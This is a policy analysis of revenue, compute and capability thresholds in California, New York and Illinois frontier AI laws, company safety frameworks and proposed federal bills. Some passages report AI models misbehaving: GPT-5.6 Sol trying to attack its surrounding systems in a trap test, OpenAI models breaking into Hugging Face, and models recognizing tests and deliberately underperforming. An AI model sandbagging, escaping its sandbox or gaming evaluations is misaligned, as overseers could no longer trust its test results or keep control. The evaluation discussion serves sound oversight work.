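Assuming steady growth, its revenue rises about 18% a month. Its revenue over the latest 12 months passes $500 million in February 2026, and its 2026 revenue passes that figure in May. In December alone it earns about $535 million while still in the lower tier. It can release new models all year without publishing a safety framework or its risk assessments.

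The delay also gives the developer time to prepare. The law allows no extra time once a company enters the upper tier, but this developer knows by May that it will enter in January. California could have shortened the delay by counting revenue over the latest 12 months and allowing four months to prepare, as the DSA does after designation. The duties would then have begun around the end of June 2026, six months sooner.

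Developers leave the tier automatically. One whose revenue falls from $600 million in 2025 to $200 million in 2026 leaves on 1 January 2027, without having to apply or wait as it would under the DSA. A developer with revenue close to $500 million could move in and out of the tier, but its status could change only once a year.

### The annual review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. It has to consult industry, academics and open-source developers, and consider thresholds used elsewhere. The statute also sets three practical tests:

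- whether a developer can tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, that the law will cover it;
- how complicated it is to work this out;
- whether anyone other than the developer can check.

Developers can predict whether they will cross a compute threshold because they plan their training runs in advance, but outsiders have trouble verifying it because most developers don't publish their compute. Last year's revenue is easy to look up, but a developer that starts training in October can't be sure which tier it will be in when it releases the model in March. Outsiders can check a listed company's revenue in its accounts, but for a private company they often have to rely on press reports.

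The review has little force because the department can only make recommendations to the legislature. Earlier drafts let the attorney general change the definition by regulation, though not to cover poorly resourced developers. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado contrasts California's review with the European Commission's power to amend its own threshold, which it apparently has not used yet.

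Maldonado explains that the compute threshold of 10^26 operations will need attention because many more models are expected to cross it. The figure comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, issued when no model had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

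The revenue test reduces this problem. If 15 companies with more than $500 million in revenue train most of those 200 models, the state will have 15 upper-tier developers to supervise. California's upper tier should therefore become over-inclusive more slowly than the EU's. The revenue test does not help cover capable models trained with less compute.

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original text used a spending test, covering developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A startup with no customers would have been in the upper tier if its investors had funded that much spending. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's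 SB 53* pointed out that the two states' tests could cover different companies.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the spending tests with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

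They also removed a clause that treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. Under the final text, a large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it can leave out a small but powerful model.

The duties still differ from California's:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
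| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Public list of large developers | None | Those that have filed a disclosure statement |
| University research | No exemption | Exempt at accredited universities in the state |
| Employee protections in the act | Yes | No |

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement of its ownership. The developer must renew the statement every two years and faces a penalty of $1,000 a day if it doesn't file. The public list of filers could spare outsiders the guesswork caused by India's lack of a register, but it won't identify developers that should have filed and didn't.

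Large developers must also pay "pro rata shares" of the regulator's costs. The act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. The European Commission lost court cases over its fee method, so New York's Department of Financial Services would be wise to settle this by regulation before it sends any bills.

### Affiliates

Both states count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A company therefore can't leave the upper tier by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no revenue. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys a laboratory with $20 million in revenue, the laboratory seems to enter the upper tier on the day of the purchase.

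Neither statute defines control. A cloud company might own 40% of a laboratory, supply its chips and sell its models without being able to appoint most of its board. If that counts as control, a small laboratory becomes a large frontier developer because of its investor's revenue. New York's disclosure rules will at least help its regulator identify such investors, since a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more.

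The affiliate rule applies to revenue but not to compute. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and its sister company adds 6 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model exceeds the threshold, but neither company's own compute does. New York defines "person" to include a group acting in concert, which probably closes this gap. California's chapter does not define the word, although a court might well treat the two companies as one developer.

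It is also unclear whether the laws cover a company that modifies another company's model. Cooley advises firms that fine-tune frontier models to check. The better reading is that most of these firms are not covered, because a frontier developer must itself have used enough compute to reach the threshold. But neither statute has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule to settle this.

### Foreign, state-backed and open-weight developers

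Neither state requires the $500 million to come from local customers, so a foreign company with enough revenue worldwide meets the revenue test. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such limit, although California courts generally presume that state law applies only within California. Ofcom's unpaid fines suggest that collecting a penalty from a developer with no American office would be hard.

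New York's definition of a person covers only nongovernmental bodies, so a laboratory that is part of a foreign ministry is outside the act. The act can still cover a government-owned company, and read literally, it counts every other company that the same government controls as an affiliate. A state-owned laboratory with no income could therefore enter the upper tier because the state also owns an oil company.

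California's SB 53 has no exemption for public bodies. It includes plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably at the University of California. If the university trained a frontier model there, its income could make it a large frontier developer.

The revenue test is weakest for developers that give their models away. A nonprofit or young startup could release the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and earn nothing from it. It would have to publish the basic report and disclose serious incidents, but not assess catastrophic risk. Yet it could not withdraw the model if a danger were discovered later, because other people would have copies. A company above the revenue threshold would have all the upper-tier duties if it released the same weights.

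California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the act's findings, which state that foundation models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. This position is reasonable while only rich companies can afford 10^26 operations, but it depends on the legislature acting again in time.

### Regulating the firm by its spending

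The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the firm instead of the model. Under its sample wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

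They argue, in part, that compute is a poor guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Compute also becomes harder to define as training changes. If a model keeps learning after release, for example, a regulator has to decide whether all the compute used to run it counts. States with the same threshold could answer such questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not another.

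They also argue that many dangers come from how a firm behaves. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or let a disgruntled employee sabotage its monitoring systems. They compare this to finance, where regulators supervise a bank as a firm because a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely changes after it leaves the factory.

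Regulating the firm also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The firm would report regularly on any new capabilities it had found, and separately when it made a major decision.

SB 53, which became law less than three months later, is a hybrid. A model triggers it, but some of its duties, such as internal governance and protecting unreleased model weights, apply to the whole firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this kind of hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. The choice between revenue and spending still matters a great deal, as shown by four hypothetical developers that have each trained one model above 10^26 operations.

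| Developer | Revenue last year | AI research spending, last year and this year | Upper tier under SB 53? | Covered at $1 billion of spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with rich investors | $50 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |
| Software company | $2 billion | $300 million | Yes | No |
| Leading AI laboratory | $5 billion | $6 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Small open-weight laboratory | $20 million | $200 million | No | No |

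A spending threshold would identify a startup that a revenue threshold misses. Including planned spending would also shorten the delay in covering a fast-growing firm, because the law could apply from the start of the year in which the firm expands.

One objection Ball and Ramakrishnan consider is that firms could divide their spending among several companies. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to look through such arrangements, such as the common control tests in banking, and that so few firms are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Their reply is convincing on splitting, and the affiliate rules in California and New York already look through such arrangements.

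The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to firms far below any spending threshold, as with the small open-weight laboratory above. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the leading firms would still pose distinctive risks that need their own rules, and that society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. But the spending threshold, like the revenue threshold, would still miss small firms with dangerous abilities.

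Spending would also be hard to verify. Listed companies publish their total research spending, but usually not the part that goes to general-purpose AI, and only a private firm knows its own plans for the coming year. A firm could stay under the threshold by budgeting $990 million or delaying a large purchase from December to January. Its lawyers could also dispute sample wording that depends on abilities comparable to "typical human cognition". Under California's three tests, spending does well on early self-determination but no better than compute on outside verification.

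### Who is covered now

California publishes no list of frontier developers and doesn't require them to register. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers that the Illinois law covers, and California uses the same definitions, which put both companies in its upper tier. xAI very probably belongs there too, since Grok 3 exceeded the compute threshold and the affiliate rule adds the revenue of the social network X, which is under common control with xAI. Google, Meta and Microsoft are far above the revenue threshold, so their status depends only on whether they have trained, or started to train, a model with enough compute.

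A company that thinks it falls outside California's upper tier doesn't have to inform the state, and the state makes no designation that the company could challenge in court. A disagreement might not become public until the attorney general sued over a missing framework. In New York, such disputes will probably become public sooner, because failing to file a disclosure statement will itself be a violation. Restructuring would achieve little in either state unless the company gave up control of its laboratory or of the businesses that earn the money.

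### Divergence between states and federal preemption

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) as a significant step beyond the other two states. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

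The three states therefore place the same developers in the upper tier but impose different duties on them. In platform law, by contrast, Texas and Florida chose different metrics as well as different threshold levels. An AI developer needs only one compute calculation and one revenue figure for all three states, but it must meet New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's audit requirement as well as California's duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois.

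The states' definitions may diverge. California's legislature could change its definitions after a yearly review while the others keep theirs. Each state also has to interpret the shared wording on compute, which leaves unclear, for example, whether generating synthetic training data counts. Developers could also raise the First Amendment objection that platforms made to size thresholds in Texas and Florida, since the AI laws require developers to publish statements about their models.

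Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, could end the arrangement. In 2025, Congress failed to impose a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*). President Trump then issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*), and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Congress has not done so, and the state laws remain in force.

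The effect of a federal law overriding the state laws would depend on what replaced them. The Great American AI Act, a draft in the House of Representatives, uses California's definition of a frontier model, according to Maldonado, so a similar federal law could keep the compute threshold and change only the duties. A law that overrode the states without setting its own rules would leave the United States with no upper tier for frontier developers. California and New York have both prepared for a milder outcome, in which Congress or a federal agency sets rules for reporting incidents. If those rules are at least as strict as a state's own, the state can accept compliance with them instead. California's yearly review must also align the state's definitions with any federal ones, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

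## Capability thresholds in company frameworks and proposed laws

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, for example at assisting cyberattacks, that triggers duties whatever the developer's size. It is meant to cover dangerous models that a revenue threshold misses because the laboratory is small, or that a compute threshold misses because training took little compute. The most detailed capability thresholds so far are in frameworks that AI companies wrote for themselves, starting with Anthropic's in September 2023.

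### From a harm to a duty

Writing a capability threshold takes four steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons that shows each of them:

1. Name a harm. Here it is an attack with such a weapon that causes catastrophic damage.
2. Define the ability that would enable it. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
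3. Test for that ability, with benchmarks and with experts who try to get the help a weapon maker would want.
4. Attach duties. Anthropic has to keep up filters that block dangerous requests, pay people who find ways around them, and protect the model against theft.

Platform laws set a numerical threshold but are vague about how to count users. Anthropic's threshold is defined in words, and experts could disagree in good faith about whether help is "significant". Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance, but stopped in October 2024 because the best tests kept changing. It now has to argue that its safeguards match the model's capabilities.

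### Who sets the level and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

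Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets a lower alert threshold on its tests, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches the level.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define their own risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

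| Framework | Who sets the level | Who tests | Who decides that a model has crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Its staff, with outside parties where appropriate | The chief executive and that officer |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Its staff and invited experts | Its leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
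| Google DeepMind | Google | Mostly its staff | Google's own governance bodies |
| EU Code of Practice | Each signatory | The signatory and, in most cases, independent evaluators | The signatory, supervised by the AI Office |

In every row, the company writes its own threshold. These thresholds also differ from one another more than the platform laws' definitions of a user do. OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do alone, while Google's depends on how much harm the model would add, which also depends on how good attackers and defenders already are. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks. The same model could therefore exceed the cyber threshold at one company, fall below it at another, and have no cyber threshold to meet at the third. The Code narrows this gap by making every signatory cover the same four dangers, though each still chooses its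 own levels.

These documents have also become partly law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Companies have responded by separating their promises from their legal duties. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for California's law and the EU Code, and kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes some practices the law does not require. If the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to put less in it, and a regulator would find it much harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

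### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

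This came a few weeks after other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involves tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

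The formal decision followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two unknown flaws it had found along the way.
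- In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a well-defended operating system.

The framework's first condition requires attacks on "many" critical systems. The published evidence covers one browser and one operating system, but OpenAI took the cautious reading and declared the threshold crossed. A company that wanted to avoid the duties could have delayed that declaration until its tests had broken into "many" systems, and no outsider could have overruled it.

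OpenAI also judged for itself that its safeguards were good enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the formal decision and 27 days after the first warning. By comparison, the EU took 13 months to designate Temu. OpenAI was faster partly because it did the measuring, deciding and complying itself, which is also the main reason to doubt the result.

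*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post from April 2025, said the Critical cyber threshold sounded "extremely high". Sixteen months later, OpenAI could no longer rule out that level of capability.

### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard these levels are to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for at most five times what they cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic defines "dramatically" as two years of progress in one. If compute and the efficiency of methods each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain, then doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

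Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the rate of progress in capabilities has to double, not just researchers' productivity. In July it addressed the case where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI tools mattered was ninefold a year, a chip shortage then cuts it to threefold, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, since two years at threefold also give ninefold. But the threshold is not crossed, because the overall rate is no higher than the old record.

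Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady total suggests that the trend will continue. That is fair, but the July wording makes this part of the threshold harder to cross. In this example, AI would be doing half the work of progress, but the policy would not count the threshold as crossed unless the models could also replace the whole research staff.

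Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. The original had committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead in highly capable models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments.

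OpenAI also revised its framework in 2025, when *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion and left it to other company policies. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation among its four dangers, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for it, so the law seems to have brought back a subject the company had dropped.

Some of these changes were improvements, because a threshold written in 2023 was partly a guess about what future models would do. But an AI company can redefine its own threshold when it gets close, which Pornhub can't do with the 45-million-user threshold.

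### One model, two scores

A model's benchmark score depends on the test setup. Suppose a model scores 95% when the tester adapts the tools and instructions to it, and 70% with the standard ones. A law with an 85% threshold would cover the model under the first setup but not the second, much as Stripchat's user count was above or below 45 million depending on whether bounce visits counted.

If the benchmark measures a dangerous ability, the higher score is probably the right one, because a determined attacker would also adapt the setup. Anthropic's 2024 revision requires tests to match the effort it expects from adversaries. The company's review that year had found that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Omitting them makes a model look weaker than it is, so a company subject to a capability threshold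 has an incentive to test less thoroughly.

Three other errors have no clear equivalent in user counts:

- A model may have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. This makes it look more capable than it is.
- A perfect score means only that the test has run out of hard questions. It can't show how far above the threshold a model is.
- A model may recognize that it is in a test and act differently. This can hide an ability, if the model deliberately underperforms, or a bad tendency.

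Frontier models already often recognize tests, and Anthropic warns in its policy that they may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". To test Astra's conduct, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This result is good news if Astra has learned to respect limits, but much less so if it has only learned to spot this kind of trap.

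Platforms' self-reported user numbers can also be wrong, but outsiders can roughly check them. The Commission rejected Pornhub's figure using estimates that Similarweb made without the company's help. To check an AI company's test results before release, an outsider needs access to the unreleased model, often with its safeguards switched off, which only the company can provide.

### Outside checks

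The evaluation group METR has done this kind of checking for Anthropic, with access to unpublished material. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) then published an updated review that took account of the changes Anthropic planned to make, so the first review had some effect.

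In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's later claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

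METR can publish its disagreement but can't change Anthropic's decision. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, which it has revised twice this year.

### The three federal bills

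*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests | What follows from the tests |
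|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

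Public debate has focused far more on who tests and who can block than on which developers the bills would cover. The clearest numbers come from the Great American AI Act, the House draft whose section on frontier AI became the original FRONTIER Act in July. According to Roll Call, the draft's main duties fall on large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the same figure California uses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that a company needs more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, a test that the state laws don't have. Under that test, a laboratory with $20 million in revenue that gave away a very powerful model would have no duties, not even to report an incident. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the July bill also applied its audits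 to large frontier developers. The revised bill may use different figures.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the target of the SAFE AI Act as "frontier artificial intelligence" and gives no size. Similarly, Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as covering "advanced AI models". The final wording of these terms will determine whether an evaluator ever examines a dangerous model from a small developer.

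The SAFE AI Act also contains an unusual kind of capability threshold. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such limits address a danger that a fixed level can miss. But Anthropic has struggled to define a doubling of the rate of progress even with access to all its models and test results, and a regulator would have to define a rate that holds up in court. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to start.

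Safety groups and supporters of private testing disagree about who should oversee AI. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to let the government rather than companies set binding standards, and to require independent audits. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, argued that AI is too hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants a market of independent verifiers who are accountable for the results.

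The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint, notes that a testing requirement works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. That limit applies to both sides. The paper adds that with about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. That seems right for the first few years, but it depends on the trigger, since government testing would be manageable for five companies but not for 50.

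### Compute first, capability second

One way to combine the metrics is to use compute or revenue to decide who has to test, and the test results to decide what they have to do, as Heim and Koessler propose for compute. Anthropic leans toward this approach in a footnote to its policy, where it asks whoever decides which developers must assess their risks to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. The argument for this is that compute and revenue are easy to check but poor guides to danger, while tests are better guides but too expensive to require of everyone.

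Invented figures can illustrate the gains and losses from combining a compute threshold with a test. Suppose developers train 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The compute threshold covers 200 models, including 40 of the dangerous ones. The test correctly flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models with heavy duties | Harmless models with heavy duties |
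|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Test every model | 1,000 | 45 | 95 |
| Compute, then test | 200 | 36 | 16 |

The combined rule spares almost all the harmless models and needs a fifth of the tests. But it misses 14 dangerous models, more than either rule alone, because the heavy duties apply only to a model that crosses the compute threshold and is then flagged by the test. Goldman and Miers's combined thresholds for platforms have the same weakness. The remedy is to set the compute threshold low, which is practical when crossing it leads only to a test. If a lower threshold covered 400 models, including all 50 dangerous ones, the test would flag 45 of the dangerous models and 35 harmless ones.

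Even a low initial threshold misses some models, such as one distilled from a rival's outputs at almost no cost. The AI Act addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold. A federal law could do the same, but someone would have to look for such models.

Revenue is a weaker first-stage test than compute because it exempts startups with rich investors and few customers. Developers also know a model's compute before training ends. OpenAI had to restrict Astra while it was still in development, so a test only at release would have come too late.

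The most serious objection is that the second stage relies on tests that models are learning to recognize. If this cut the share of dangerous models the tests catch, among those they are given, from 90% to 45%, the combined rule in the example would give heavy duties to only 18 of the 50 dangerous models, while compute alone would still cover 40. A passing score should therefore not release a developer from every duty. A developer above the compute threshold could still have to report serious incidents and protect its model against theft, whatever the test results, because these duties are much less burdensome than a halt in training.
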